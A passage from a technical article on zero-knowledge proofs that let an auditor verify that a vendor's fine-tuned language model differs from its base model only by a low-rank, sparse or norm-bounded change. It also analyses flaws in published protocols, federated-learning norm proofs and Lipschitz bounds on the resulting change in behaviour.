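In the quarters example, BA is the original matrix and the entries of E are −0.05, 0.1, −0.1 and −0.05, all within 0.125 of zero. The vendor proves the equation at a random point, as before, and uses range checks to prove the bounds on E's entries.

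The tolerance must scale with the size of each weight. BF16 numbers between 1 and 2 are 1/128 apart, so a weight of 1.5 needs a tolerance of about 0.004 to allow for rounding. If the auditor allowed 0.004 for every weight, a weight of 0.01 could change by 39%, which is 64 times the spacing between BF16 numbers of that size. A dishonest vendor could use this slack to adjust each small weight separately, and most weights in a language model are small.

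With the right tolerance for each entry, and a proof that W* contains only valid BF16 numbers, W0 + BA determines every entry of W* except where a sum lies exactly halfway between two BF16 numbers. The stored change may have rank 768, but the vendor chose only the 12,288 numbers in B and A for each matrix, which is the restriction the auditor wanted.

The proof needs a few lookups for each of the 28 million entries in GPT-2's attention matrices, while *Sable* needs about 700 billion lookups for a single long sequence through a larger model. The vendor must also do the merge with exactly the arithmetic that the proof describes. Training software usually computes BA in 32-bit floating point, and its small errors could make an entry near a midpoint round the other way, so the vendor should redo the merge in integer arithmetic and ship that result.

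Some vendors may already have a reason to define their releases like this. Sandha and colleagues train the adapter through the rounding step, so the training loss is always computed with round(W + BA), the weights they will ship. A vendor that trains this way would have to prove the same relation it used in training. Their release scored 69.1 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line tasks, against 60.7 for the base model. An ordinary LoRA adapter trained on the same data lost most of its benefit when it was merged.

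### Keeping the adapter separate

The other remedy is to leave the update unmerged, with the vendor committing to B and A separately and running them alongside W0. Their shapes then limit the update's rank, so a rank test is unnecessary. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* uses this approach inside a training proof. It hashes the frozen weights and has the circuit check them against public commitments, so each training step can change only A and B.

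*Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (2026) applies the same idea with trusted hardware in place of proofs. The system loads the frozen base model and the adapter separately and checks the adapter's list of matrices, their shapes and number types, the rank and the scaling factor. In the experiment, a rank-16 adapter for the small model Qwen3-0.6B had 392 matrices, two for each of seven weight matrices in each of 28 layers. These checks are easy when the checker can read the adapter, but a client has to trust the hardware manufacturer, and the guarantee covers only the machine that ran the check.

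A commitment to a separate adapter does not show whether the serving software applies it correctly. On a smaller model of the same family, Sandha and colleagues found that their serving software rounded the base output before adding the adapter's contribution, which cut the adapter to between 0.4 and 0.5 of its strength. The software also silently ignored 80 of the 232 modules in an earlier adapter. An inference proof for W0 + BA would catch both faults.

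The merged and unmerged versions of a model can also behave differently. *Sol-H3* (2026), a project to speed up the video model MiniMax-H3, found that merging an adapter into BF16 weights changed the model's numerical predictions by 35%, measured as relative error against the unmerged version. The difference was about 6% when the merged weights stayed in 32-bit precision. If a vendor proves a rank limit for a separate adapter and then serves a merged copy, the proof therefore applies to a different model from the one being served.

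A few training methods avoid the conflict by making the merge exact. *QA-LoRA* (2023) targets quantised models, which store weights as short integers and give each small group of weights a shared scale and offset. It restricts the adapter to one number per group, which makes the adapter less flexible but means that merging changes only the offsets. A vendor could then prove that the integers are identical in both models and that only the offsets changed, which is a much simpler statement than one about rounding.

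If the hospital vendor serves many customers from one copy of the base model, it will keep the adapters separate anyway. If it ships a merged model, it needs the proof that includes the rounding errors.

### What ZKLoRA proves

ZKLoRA, by Roy and colleagues, also concerns private adapters, but it proves something different. A user has a public base model, and a contributor has a LoRA adapter that it doesn't want to hand over until the user pays. The user wants to see whether the adapter works with its model before paying.

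The two run the model together. When the computation reaches an adapted matrix W, the user computes Wx from the input x and sends x to the contributor, who returns d = BAx. The user adds the two and continues. Afterwards, the contributor proves for each adapted matrix that it computed d correctly:

```
R_module = { (x, d ; B, A) :  d = BAx }
```

For GPT-2 with 48 adapted matrices, generating a proof took about 35 seconds per matrix, plus 44 seconds to set up its circuit. Generating all 48 proofs one after another would take about 28 minutes, excluding setup, for an input of only 15 tokens. Checking each proof takes one to two seconds.

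This relation contains neither C0 nor C*. A proof of it shows only that some pair of small matrices turns x into d. It doesn't show that the contributor uses the same adapter elsewhere, or that a released model is the sum of the base and this adapter. An adapter filled with random numbers would also pass, and the user would notice only from the quality of the output. Roy and colleagues describe ZKLoRA as verifying "compatibility and lineage", but the lineage part holds only for the user, who ran the base model and knows where x came from. An outside auditor doesn't know this. The paper leaves commitments to these inputs as future work. Roy and colleagues have since added them to the software, but the function that checks a commitment needs the original inputs.

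The protocol also lets the user recover the adapter's product BA, even though the proofs are zero-knowledge, because the user sees both x and BAx. In GPT-2, x has 768 entries and BAx is linear in x, so the user can solve for BA exactly after seeing the answers for 768 linearly independent inputs. Each token supplies one input, so about 52 batches of 15 tokens could be enough. A contributor could limit the number of queries, or keep the later layers of the model private as well.

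### Counting the changed weights

Shang and colleagues also set a structural limit on the number of changed weights. A change is k-sparse if at most k entries of Δ are non-zero. The vendor should be able to prove that a change is k-sparse without revealing which weights changed.

It commits to two lists as long as the model. One is Δ', the changes it admits to. The other is an indicator u, which has a 1 at each changed position and a 0 elsewhere. The vendor then proves that every entry of u is 0 or 1, that the entries add up to at most k, that Δ' is zero wherever u is zero, and that W* − W0 equals Δ'. The last statement covers every weight in the model, so the verifier tests it with a random vector r:

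```
W0 = (10, 20, 30, 40)     W* = (10, 25, 30, 40)
Δ' = ( 0,  5,  0,  0)     u  = ( 0,  1,  0,  0)     k = 1
r  = ( 3, 14, 15, 92)

r·W* − r·W0 = 14·5        = 70      r·Δ' = 70     accept

If the vendor also raised the last weight by 1:
r·W* − r·W0 = 14·5 + 92   = 162 = 65 mod 97       reject
```

An undeclared change escapes detection only if the random numbers happen to cancel it, which has probability 1/|F|. The proof must check that u contains only zeros and ones. Otherwise, a vendor that changed three weights could use the entries 1, 1 and 96, which add up to 1 modulo 97.

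As written, the test requires the verifier to hold a random vector with one entry per model parameter. With a 255-bit field, that vector takes up about 4 GB for GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters, and nearly 13 TB for Llama 4 Maverick. Shang and colleagues generate the vector from a short seed, so nobody has to send it. But the verifier still has to confirm that the prover used the vector generated from that seed. If the verifier expands the seed itself, its work grows with the size of the model, and the protocol loses the short checking time stated in its succinctness theorem.

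Structured randomness avoids this problem because the verifier picks 27 random numbers, the coordinates of a point s, instead of 124 million. With the weights numbered in binary, the entry of r at position i is eq(s, i), the factor from the multilinear extension. The product r·W* is then the value of the multilinear extension of W* at s, which a polynomial commitment can open directly. The chance of missing an undeclared change rises from 1/|F| to 27/|F|, which makes no practical difference in a large field.

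Powers of a single random number, r = (1, s, s², …), also work, with an error of up to 124 million/|F|. This bound is about 2^−228 in a 255-bit field but nearly 6% in a 31-bit one, so a system with a small field must draw s from a larger extension field. The conditions on u reduce to sumchecks of the same kind, so the length of the proof need not depend on k.

That matters because realistic values of k are large. Shang and colleagues measured proof sizes for at most 100 changed weights, but even prefix tuning, which they name as a use for the sparse protocol, changes more than that. Prefix tuning trains a few artificial tokens placed before every prompt. With 20 such tokens in GPT-2, 15,360 numbers change.

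Ordinary fine-tuning changes far more. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) found that supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers, typically left only 0.6% to 18.8% of the weights exactly the same in BF16. Reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from scores for its own answers, left between 36% and 92% unchanged. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (2025) similarly found that reinforcement learning effectively updates 5% to 30% of the weights, spread over nearly all the matrices, and that the change to almost every matrix has nearly full rank.

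A model the size of GPT-2 after reinforcement learning would therefore fail any useful rank limit and need a sparse limit k of 6 to 37 million. The auditor could allow this, but a vendor that can choose 6 million weights and set each one freely has a lot of freedom to alter the model. By comparison, rank-8 adapters for all of GPT-2's attention matrices contain about 590,000 numbers. The sparse limit suits small, targeted edits and prefix tuning better than labs' usual training methods.

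A merged LoRA adapter falls between the low-rank and sparse cases. If it changed 2.6% of the attention weights in GPT-2, as Sandha and colleagues' adapter did in a larger model, about 740,000 entries would change. The vendor could pass a sparsity test with that limit without proving anything about rounding. But any other change to that many weights would also pass, so the auditor would learn less than from a proof of the relation with B and A.

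### The prototype

Shang and colleagues built a prototype that uses KZG commitments for the rank test and Merkle trees for long lists of weights. They tested it on a language model with 7 billion weights, an image classifier and a small six-layer network, using one A100 graphics card. A rank-8 proof is 4 to 10 KB per matrix, and a proof that at most 100 weights changed is 3 to 5 KB. The proof for the whole language model is 3.8 MB and takes 8.2 minutes to generate and about 310 milliseconds to verify.

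They also tested changes that break the limits. They report that the rank test catches a change of rank above 8 with probability above 99.999%, and that the sparse test misses an undeclared change with probability below 10^−10. Confirming the second figure by experiment would take about 30 billion trials, so it presumably comes from the formulas. The tests don't address an attacker who looks for mistakes in how challenges are hashed, and such mistakes have caused several deployed proof systems to fail.

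Verification is fast because the prototype batches the checks, merging many KZG openings into a few. The full proof combines thousands of block proofs, and checking them one by one, at 5 milliseconds or more each, would take at least ten seconds. Proving time is no obstacle for a vendor that updates its model every few months, since even ten times the reported figure would be 82 minutes per update.

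The proof is much smaller than the 7 billion weights, but a description of the vendor's change would also be much smaller than the model. For GPT-2, the rank-8 adapters for all 48 attention matrices take about 1.2 MB in a 16-bit format, while 48 rank proofs of the reported size would take 0.2 to 0.5 MB. If the adapter were not secret, the vendor could send it, and the auditor could merge it into W0 and compare the result with W*. So for LoRA on a small model, the proof mainly keeps the adapter secret and saves at most about a megabyte of bandwidth. On larger models, the adapters grow with the width of the matrices, while the rank proofs stay the same size.

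### Whether short proofs need a structured change

Shang and colleagues chose rank, sparsity and overall size because each has a simple algebraic form. They also offer a theorem meant to show that some such structure is necessary. It states that for unstructured changes, any non-interactive proof must have a length proportional to n, the number of weights. Their example of an unstructured set is all changes to at most a fixed fraction of the weights, in arbitrary positions. The theorem doesn't apply to real systems, and its proof has gaps. If the theorem did apply, auditors could write only policies with a convenient structure.

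The theorem assumes soundness and zero-knowledge against parties with unlimited computing power. Any system with short commitments already lacks this security. Shang and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't rule out short proofs that are sound against provers with realistic computing power.

The theorem's model also drops the commitments and gives the verifier both W0 and W*. This makes the problem trivial, although Shang and colleagues say it only strengthens the result. A verifier that holds both models can count the differences itself, so an empty proof is complete, sound and perfectly zero-knowledge. That contradicts the theorem as stated.

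The error is in the reduction, which borrows a result from communication complexity, the study of how much two parties must communicate to compute something. One party holds W0, the other holds W*, and they must determine from a single message whether W0 and W* are close or far apart. The reduction has the party with W* run the prover and send the proof to the other, who runs the verifier. But the prover also needs W0, and the verifier needs W*, so neither party can run its part of the protocol.

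The borrowed result also concerns a harder problem. Jayram, Kumar and Sivakumar (2008), in *The One-Way Communication Complexity of Hamming Distance*, gave a simple proof that a message proportional to n is necessary to distinguish two strings that differ in at most n/2 − √n places from two that differ in at least n/2 + √n, a gap of just 2√n. Shang and colleagues need only distinguish at most t differences from at least 3t, where t is a fixed fraction of n.

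A short message is enough for that. Suppose t is 10% of n. One party sends the other 100 random positions and its values there. The other party counts the mismatches with its own string and answers "far" if there are more than 20. It expects 10 mismatches if the strings differ in 10% of places and 30 if they differ in 30%. In either case, it will be wrong less than 2% of the time, however long the strings are.

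The general-purpose SNARK Groth16 also has short proofs, which are 192 bytes long for any condition that fits into a circuit, including "at most a tenth of the weights changed". An algebraic structure can save the prover time, but a short proof doesn't require one. The auditor can therefore ask for a condition like W* = round(W0 + BA), under which the stored change is neither low-rank nor very sparse, and the proof can still be short.

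## Proving that a weight change is small

Rank and sparsity limits suit LoRA and small edits, but ordinary fine-tuning changes most weights slightly, in no simple pattern. An auditor can instead limit the size of such changes. The GPT-2 policy that Shang and colleagues describe lets the feed-forward and normalisation layers change in any pattern as long as the total change stays small.

One way to measure the size of a weight change is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. For the change [[3, 4], [6, 8]], it is √(9 + 16 + 36 + 64) = √125, or about 11.2. The auditor sets a limit ε for each matrix, and the vendor must prove that the norm of the change, W* − W0, is at most ε.

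Rounding affects a norm limit much less than a rank limit. Rounding both models to whole units changes each entry of their difference by at most one unit, so for a 768 × 768 matrix it changes the norm by at most 768 units. If a unit is 1/65,536, that is about 0.012, which the auditor can add to ε to allow for rounding.

### The random-projection test

Shang and colleagues avoid adding up millions of squares by testing random combinations of the change's entries. The vendor commits to W0 and W*. Then m random vectors are fixed, each with one entry of +1 or −1 per weight. The vendor computes the projections z_1, …, z_m, where z_i is the sum of the change's entries with signs taken from the i-th vector.

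In the example, the eight possible sign patterns (ignoring an overall flip) give projections of size 21, 5, 9, 7, 13, 3, 1 and 15. Their squares average exactly 125, the squared norm of the change. The average equals the squared norm for any change, because the cross terms cancel on average. Large projections therefore tend to appear when the change is large but not when it is small.

The vendor commits to each z_i, proves that it is the right combination of the two committed models, and proves with a range check that its size is at most a threshold τ. The verifier sees none of the projections. The formulas for the threshold and the number of projections are

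```
τ = ε · √( 2 ln(2m/δ) )        m = 4 ln(1/δ) / ε²,  rounded up
```

where δ is the error probability that the auditor will tolerate.

The formula for m, the number of projections, can't be right, because its result depends on the scale of the weights. If the vendor multiplies all the weights and the limit ε by 10, every projection and the threshold also grow tenfold, so each check has the same outcome as before. But the formula now gives a hundredth as many projections. With δ = 0.005, it gives about 212,000 projections when ε is 0.01 and only one when ε is 10.

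### What 40 projections certify

With 40 projections and δ = 0.005, the published threshold is more than four times the limit. Suppose the vendor exceeds the limit by half, with a change spread over many weights. Each projection then behaves like a normally distributed number with standard deviation 1.5ε, so the test's chance of catching it is easy to work out (Z is a standard normal variable):

```
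τ = ε · √(2 ln 16,000) = ε · √(2 × 9.68)          = 4.40 ε
P(one projection exceeds τ) = P(|Z| > 4.40/1.5)    = 0.0034
P(at least one of 40 does)  = 1 − (1 − 0.0034)^40  = 0.13
```

The test rejects this change about 13% of the time, or 63 times in 500. Shang and colleagues report 498 rejections in 500 trials at this size, which contradicts their own bound on large projections at these settings. Under that bound, a projection of a change of size 1.5ε, whatever its shape, exceeds 4.40ε with probability at most 0.027, so 40 projections can catch the change at most 67% of the time.

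A lower threshold of about 2.3ε would give the reported rate, but then about 60% of honest changes of size ε would fail. The experiment may have used settings different from those in the formulas, or test changes that were easier to tell apart.

The test catches a change spread across many weights 99.5% of the time only if the change is at least about 2.9ε. If the vendor puts the whole change into one weight, every projection equals plus or minus that change, so a change of up to 4.4ε always passes. More projections don't help, because the threshold rises with their number, m.

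*Probability Mass of Rademacher Sums Beyond One Standard Deviation* (Dvořák and Klein, 2021) proves that a random ±1 combination of any fixed numbers is at least as large as their norm with probability at least 3/16. In the example, this happens for three of the eight patterns, which give 21, 13 and 15. So if the norm of the change exceeds 4.4ε, all 40 projections stay below the threshold with probability at most (13/16)^40, or about one in 4,000. An auditor who runs the published protocol should therefore read an accepted proof as a limit of 4.4ε.

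### A bound used the wrong way round

An earlier version of the paper claimed that an accepted change has norm at most (1 + γ)ε for some unspecified constant γ. The newest version makes a much stronger claim by giving a formula for γ, which comes to 0.35 for 40 projections and δ = 0.005. According to the theorem, changes above 1.35ε therefore fail at least 99.5% of the time, but by the calculation above, a spread-out change of 1.35ε fails about 4% of the time.

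The error is in the first step of the proof. Shang and colleagues start from a standard lemma about a change with norm ‖Δ‖:

```
P( |z| > t )  ≤  2 · exp( −t² / (2‖Δ‖²) )
```

Under this inequality, large projections are rare, which helps show that an honest vendor passes, since a change within the limit seldom gives a projection above τ. To show that a dishonest vendor fails, the proof needs the opposite, that a large change gives large projections often enough. Instead it keeps the same right-hand side and changes the left-hand side to P(|z| ≤ τ). For a change of 1.35ε, the altered inequality implies that a projection stays below the threshold at most 1% of the time, but the true figure is 99.9%.

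The result of Dvořák and Klein is a statement of the kind the proof needs, but it gives the weaker limit of 4.4ε.

Even if the 0.5% error were correct, it would be too large for a proof that the vendor publishes. With Fiat–Shamir, a vendor whose change fails can alter the random string in its commitment and get new signs, so it needs about 200 attempts on average to pass. A larger, spread-out change of 5ε still passes about once in 190 million attempts. For a 768 × 768 matrix, one graphics card could make that many attempts within hours. Each attempt takes fewer than two million additions on average, because the vendor can give up at the first projection that is too large.

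The same test can reach an error of 2^−128 with 428 projections if the auditor accepts a certified limit of 4.9ε. To enforce a limit of ε, the auditor would have to set the protocol's limit to about ε/5, and honest vendors would have to keep their weight changes below that.

### Adding up the squares of the projections

A better test uses the sum of the squared projections instead of the largest projection. Each squared projection equals the squared norm on average, so the sum divided by the number of projections, m, estimates the quantity the auditor cares about. RiseFL, the system Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2023) present in *Secure and Verifiable Data Collaboration with Low-Cost Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, uses this test but draws the entries of the random vectors from a normal distribution instead of using ±1. The sum of the squared projections, divided by the squared norm, then follows a chi-square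 distribution with m degrees of freedom, whose values are in standard tables.

Only the norm enters this distribution, so a vendor gains nothing by concentrating its change in one weight. With 40 projections and a threshold of 66.8ε², which an honest change of size exactly ε exceeds 0.5% of the time, the two tests compare like this:

| Size of the change | Largest projection: change spread over many weights | Largest projection: change to one weight | Sum of squares: any change |
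|---|---|---|---|
| ε (allowed) | 0.04% rejected | 0% | 0.5% |
| 1.35ε | 4% | 0% | 62% |
| 1.5ε | 13% | 0% | 88% |
| 2ε | 68% | 0% | 99.95% |
| 2.9ε | 99.6% | 0% | Over 99.99% |

Zhu and colleagues use at least 1,000 projections and set the threshold so that an honest party fails with probability 2^−128. With 1,000 projections, a change of 1.2 times the limit will very probably pass, and a change of 1.4 times the limit will fail about 999 times in 1,000. That is enough in their setting because the vectors depend on a random number that the server sends after the commitments, so nobody can retry in private. A vendor making a proof on its own can retry in private, so the chance that an oversized change passes has to be far smaller. By the chi-square formula, that chance falls to 2^−128 at about 1.8 times the limit.

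The prover's extra work is modest. It has to prove that the projections and 1,000 squares are correct and that the squares sum to less than the threshold. However, the verifier still needs the long random vectors. The structured randomness that solves this problem for the sparse test doesn't work here because its entries are huge field elements, which would make every projection huge too.

### Proving the exact sum

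The vendor can also prove the sum of squares itself, with no statistical slack:

```
R_norm = { (C0, C*, L ; W0, W*, r0, r*) :
           C0 = Com(W0; r0),  C* = Com(W*; r*),
           |W*_i − W0_i| < 2^23  for every weight i,
           Σ over i of (W*_i − W0_i)²  ≤  L }
```

To prove that the Frobenius norm of a weight change is at most ε, the vendor shows that the sum of the squared changes is at most L, which is ε² in the units of the encoded weights. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, the sum has 16.8 million terms, and sumcheck proves it in 24 rounds, with the prover sending a quadratic polynomial in each. At the end, the verifier needs the multilinear extension of the change at one random point, which is the difference between the openings of the changed weights W* and the original weights W0 at that point. The vendor commits to the sum instead of revealing it, and a range check shows that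 L minus the sum isn't negative.

In a 255-bit field, a false total passes with probability at most 48/|F|, or about 2^−249, so a cheating prover can't realistically succeed by retrying. The quadratics take about 2.3 KB before masking. The prover's part of the sumcheck takes fewer than 100 million multiplications, or a few seconds on one processor core.

The proof has to bound each entry of the weight change because it computes the sum of squares only modulo p. For example, with p = 97, the change (3, 4, 6, 8) has a sum of squares of 125, which is 28 modulo 97. It would pass a norm limit of 6, since 28 is below 36, although its norm is 11.2. If every entry is below 2^23 in magnitude, the sum of 16.8 million squares stays below 2^70 and can't wrap around a 255-bit prime. With a 31-bit prime, the sum wraps around once the squared entries average 128, so the prover has to split the matrix into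 blocks, prove a sum for each, and add the sums as integers.

Projections with ±1 entries also need a range check on the committed weights. Without one, a prover could change two weights by 49 each in the toy field, where p = 97. Their changes add to 98, which equals 1 in the field, and subtract to 0, so every projection has size 0 or 1, no matter how many the verifier requests. The same attack works for any odd prime p, because (p + 1)/2 acts as one half.

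*PINE* (Rothblum, Omri and colleagues, 2023) gives a more efficient defence against wraparound when two servers hold random shares of a vector and check it together. It proves the exact sum of squares modulo the prime, then tests for wraparound by projecting the vector onto random vectors of −1s, 0s and 1s. In the example with two changes of 49, a random vector with a zero at just one of them gives a projection of size 49, which is clearly too large. The random test can be crude because it only has to distinguish totals below the limit from totals at least as large as the prime, which are far apart. The exact sum then enforces the limit.

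Rothblum and colleagues also describe an earlier protocol that required little communication but relied on the random test alone to enforce the bound. It could accept vectors 50 times over the bound, even with a permissive error rate of 1%.

Shang and colleagues justify their projections partly by comparison with Groth16. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, they report 11 hours for Groth16, against 19 seconds and a 67 KB proof for the projections. The 11 hours may be an extrapolation from the 42 minutes they give for Groth16 on a 1,024 × 1,024 matrix, because the larger matrix has 16 times as many entries and the time is almost exactly 16 times as long.

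The comparison with Groth16 makes the exact approach look slower than it needs to be. Standard Groth16 has no table lookups, so it needs a multiplication for every bit of every range check. With lookups, a 24-bit check takes two table lookups per weight, or 34 million for the whole matrix. *Sable*'s prover handles 700 billion lookups in 398 seconds, and at that rate the checks would take a fiftieth of a second. *Sable* benefits from a small field, and a real proof has fixed overhead, but the exact approach could be several hundred times slower than this and still take less than 19 seconds. Shang and colleagues mention sumcheck-based systems as alternatives in their related work, and a comparison with one of those would have been more informative.

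The exact proof would also work for a whole model. For GPT-2's 124 million weights, proving the sum takes 27 rounds, and the auditor can use both an overall limit and a limit for each matrix.

### Bounded updates in federated learning

Cryptographers have worked on a similar problem for longer in federated learning, where many clients, such as phones or hospitals, train a shared model without pooling their data. In each round, a server sends out the current model, each client trains it on its own data and returns an update, and the server adds up the updates. Because an update can reveal the client's data, many systems use secure aggregation, a protocol that shows the server only the sum.

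Secure aggregation also hides misbehaviour. One client can steer the whole model by sending an update a thousand times larger than the others. A server that sees each update can cap its norm, but encryption complicates such checks, as *ByzSFL* (2025) notes. *Keyed Provenance Watermarking with Complementary Lattice-Based Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2026) makes the same point and describes zero-knowledge proofs as the complement to secure aggregation. Each client proves that its hidden update is within the norm limit, and the server leaves out any update whose proof fails.

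The early systems proved this exactly, but had to do work for every parameter. In *RoFL* (2021), a client commits to each parameter of its update separately, then adds range proofs and proofs that it has squared the numbers correctly. To prove a limit on the norm of an update with 262,000 parameters, the client sends 75 MB, 72 times the size of the plain update. Proving a limit on the largest entry instead takes 51 MB.

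EIFFeL (Chowdhury and colleagues, 2022) splits each update into shares and spreads them among the other clients, who check one another's proofs. The server does very little, but every client has to process material from all the others. ACORN (Bell and colleagues, 2023) builds on a secure-aggregation protocol with small messages. Its norm proofs use the fact that a whole number is a sum of four squares exactly when it is not negative. This keeps the computing time from growing with the number of bits per parameter.

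Ma, Karthikeyan and Guo (2025), in *Armadillo*, use the same fact and spell out the proof. To show that the norm of x is at most B, the client finds four integers that make up the difference:

```
B² = ‖x‖² + a1² + a2² + a3² + a4²

x = (3, 4, 6, 8),  B = 12:   144 − 125 = 19 = 4² + 1² + 1² + 1²
                   B = 11:   121 − 125 = −4,  no solution
```

The client proves the equation modulo a large prime and also proves a bound on every entry to rule out wraparound. As in *PINE*, this bound can be loose because the prime is so large. Ma and colleagues also point out that their proof system handles the product of two committed vectors, so to prove a norm the client must show that both vectors are the same. Otherwise the client could pair x with a different vector, such as all zeros, chosen to give whatever norm it wanted.

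RiseFL saves most by replacing the check on every parameter with 1,000 projections. Zhu and colleagues compared it with the other three systems for an update of 100,000 parameters and 100 clients, using one processor thread on each side:

| System | How it checks the norm | Time per client | Server time | Sent per client |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EIFFeL | Exactly, by the other clients | 1,536 s | 19 s | 12.5 GB |
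| RoFL | Exactly, with range proofs per parameter | 502 s | 8,563 s | 36.6 MB |
| ACORN | Exactly, with four squares | 261 s | 5,091 s | 0.3 MB |
| RiseFL | 1,000 projections, sum of squares | 9.3 s | 219 s | 3.5 MB |

RiseFL's designers took these measurements themselves, and they had to write their own version of EIFFeL. RiseFL's advantage depends on the size of the update. With 1,000 parameters, a client takes 1.6 seconds with RiseFL and 2.6 seconds with ACORN. With a million parameters, RiseFL took 79 seconds on a machine with 16 GB of memory, and the other three systems ran out of memory.

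RoFL and the basic version of ACORN can detect a bad update but must then abandon the round, so a single client can stall the training. EIFFeL, RiseFL and a more robust version of ACORN remove the cheater and continue. However, the robust version of ACORN needs 9 to 13 exchanges between the server and 1,000 clients, and each exchange means waiting for slow phones. Armadillo needs only three exchanges, but about 1.6 times as much computation from each client. Armadillo's privacy guarantee assumes that the server follows the protocol, though it still holds if the server tries to learn clients' private data and colludes with some of them.

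In systems with two servers that don't collude, the proof can add very little communication. For an update of a million entries, Rothblum and colleagues' method adds 0.49% to what the client sends. The earlier method, which shares every bit separately, adds more than 1,500%.

In *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (September 2026), clients instead scale each update to norm 1, commit to the scaled parameters and the original norm, and can prove that the scaled vector is well formed. Rounding makes the scaled vector's norm slightly inexact, so the proof allows a small interval around the target. The server sees the updates, so the proofs don't hide them from it.

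### Why these designs don't transfer directly

The server immediately adds a federated client's update to many others, so an update 1.2 times the limit barely affects the shared model. Zhu and colleagues calculate that with 1,000 projections, a cheating client can expect to add at most 1.24 times what an exact check would allow, and that 9,000 projections reduce this to 1.08 times. The hospital vendor's change is not averaged with others, so any excess the test allows ends up in the released model.

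The federated server is also present during the proof. Once the clients have committed, it supplies a random number from which everyone derives the vectors. RiseFL doesn't let the server pick the vectors itself, because specially chosen ones could reveal parts of a client's update. A vendor's proof may have to convince hospitals and regulators that weren't present, including some that read it years later, so the error tolerated in a RiseFL client's proof is too high for a vendor's.

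Most of these systems commit to each parameter separately, because the server needs to add the clients' commitments together and recover only the sum. RiseFL sends about 31 bytes per parameter, which is acceptable for an image classifier with a few million parameters. For a language model with 7 billion weights, the commitments would take over 200 GB, far more than the model itself. A vendor doesn't need to add commitments from different parties, so it can use a 48-byte polynomial commitment, with a sumcheck to prove the sum of the squares.

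Finally, the server in these systems already has the model that each client started from, so the client commits only to the update. The vendor, however, has to prove a limit on the difference between two hidden models, in a proof that opens both commitments. The closest federated equivalent is an extension of RiseFL in which the server publishes a reference vector and each client proves that its update lies within a set distance of it. Another extension also limits the update's direction by requiring a minimum cosine similarity with the reference. An auditor could similarly require a vendor's change to point roughly the same way as a public fine-tune that the auditor has already tested.

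## What limits on weight change say about a model's behaviour

The hospitals care how the updated model handles their patients' notes, but a difference proof covers only the model's weights. To rely on such a proof, the auditor needs an argument that the model still behaves acceptably after a change that is small or has rank at most 8.

### The Lipschitz bound

A function has a Lipschitz bound L if changing its input by some amount never changes its output by more than L times that amount. Here the input that changes is the set of weights. Let f(x; W) be the scores that a network with weights W gives to the possible next tokens after the text x. If the vendor has proved that the norm of its weight change is at most ε, then for every x

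```
‖f(x; W*) − f(x; W0)‖  ≤  L · ‖W* − W0‖  ≤  Lε
```

Suppose L is 2 and ε is 0.01. No score can then move by more than 0.02, so wherever the base model's top token leads the runner-up by more than 0.04, the updated model picks the same token. The 0.02 limit would hold for every prompt, including a secret trigger that no test could find, and much of the lab's safety evaluation of W0 would carry over to W*. L only has to cover weights within ε of W0, so the lab could compute it once and publish it.

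Shang and colleagues mention this bound in their conclusion and add that it can be conservative. For deep networks that is an understatement, because the usual way of calculating L multiplies one factor per layer. Take a network of 12 layers that alternates between two matrices and has no non-linear function:

```
A = [[2, 0  ],     B = [[0.5, 0],     BA = [[1, 0],
     [0, 0.5]]          [0,   2]]           [0, 1]]

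Layers: A, B, A, B, …, A, B          so f(x) = x

Input x = (0.6, 0.8), which has size 1
Change the first layer's 2 to 2.1, so ε = 0.1

New output                  (0.63, 0.8)
Actual change               0.03
Largest possible change     0.2       (any first-layer change of size 0.1)
Lipschitz bound             2^11 × 0.1 = 204.8
```

Each layer shrinks exactly what the layer before it stretched, so the doublings never accumulate. The bound still allows for 11 doublings after the first layer, because each matrix can double the size of some input. A bound of 205 is useless to the auditor when the output has size 1. With 100 layers, the bound would be about 6 × 10^28, while the largest possible change would still be 0.2.

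In this example, one can find the true limit by multiplying the matrices together, but the non-linear functions in a real network prevent that. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (Newhouse, Hess and colleagues, 2025) explains that the exact Lipschitz constant is computationally hard to find, so researchers settle for looser bounds assembled from the network's components.

These bounds grow in the same way as the one in the example. *Label Differential Privacy via Aggregation* (2023) gives an explicit constant for a network of n layers whose weight matrices each have Frobenius norm at most K. For K well above 1, it is close to √n · K^n. A 768 × 768 identity matrix, which leaves its input unchanged, has norm 27.7, so twelve layers with that norm give a constant of about 7 × 10^17. *The Probabilistic Fault Tolerance of Neural Networks in the Continuous Limit* (2019) instead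 uses the spectral norm, which measures how far a matrix can stretch an input, but calls the resulting estimate loose because this norm is rarely below 1, so the product of the layers' norms grows exponentially with depth.

Measuring each layer's change relative to the layer's own size helps only a little. *Optimisation & Generalisation in Networks of Neurons* (2022) uses this measure to bound the change in output for networks without non-linear functions. If every layer changes by 1%, the factors of 1.01 multiply, and after 100 layers the bound allows the output to change by 170%. That percentage is relative to the largest output the layers' norms permit, which is itself an overestimate.

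Newhouse and colleagues show how large the bounds are for language models. They trained transformers, the kind of network behind current language models, while holding the Lipschitz bound down. This bound covers changes to the input rather than the weights, but the two are closely linked because a change to one layer's weights affects the output only by changing the next layer's input. An ordinary transformer with 145 million weights predicted 39.4% of next tokens correctly. A network of the same size with a bound below 10 predicted 21.2% correctly, and matching the ordinary model required a bound of 10^264.

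If L were that large for weight changes too, the vendor would have to keep its change below 10^−264 to guarantee that the scores move by less than 1. The smallest possible change to a BF16 weight is about 10^−40, so the guarantee would cover only an unchanged model. An ordinary transformer lacks even this bound because standard self-attention has no Lipschitz constant that covers all inputs, so Newhouse and colleagues had to modify it.

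Tighter bounds may be possible for small models. Newhouse and colleagues trained an image classifier with a bound of 15.2 that was as accurate as an ordinary one with a bound of 7,619. But the lab would have to train W0 this way from the start, and for language models the loss of accuracy is still severe.

### Measured sensitivity

Real networks stay far from the worst case. In the transformer with the bound of 10^264, the largest activation (a number passed between layers) was 160 over a batch of 393,000 tokens. An auditor might therefore measure how much typical changes affect the model's output and use that figure in place of L. Shang and colleagues suggest a similar approach, a sensitivity analysis for each task, as future work.

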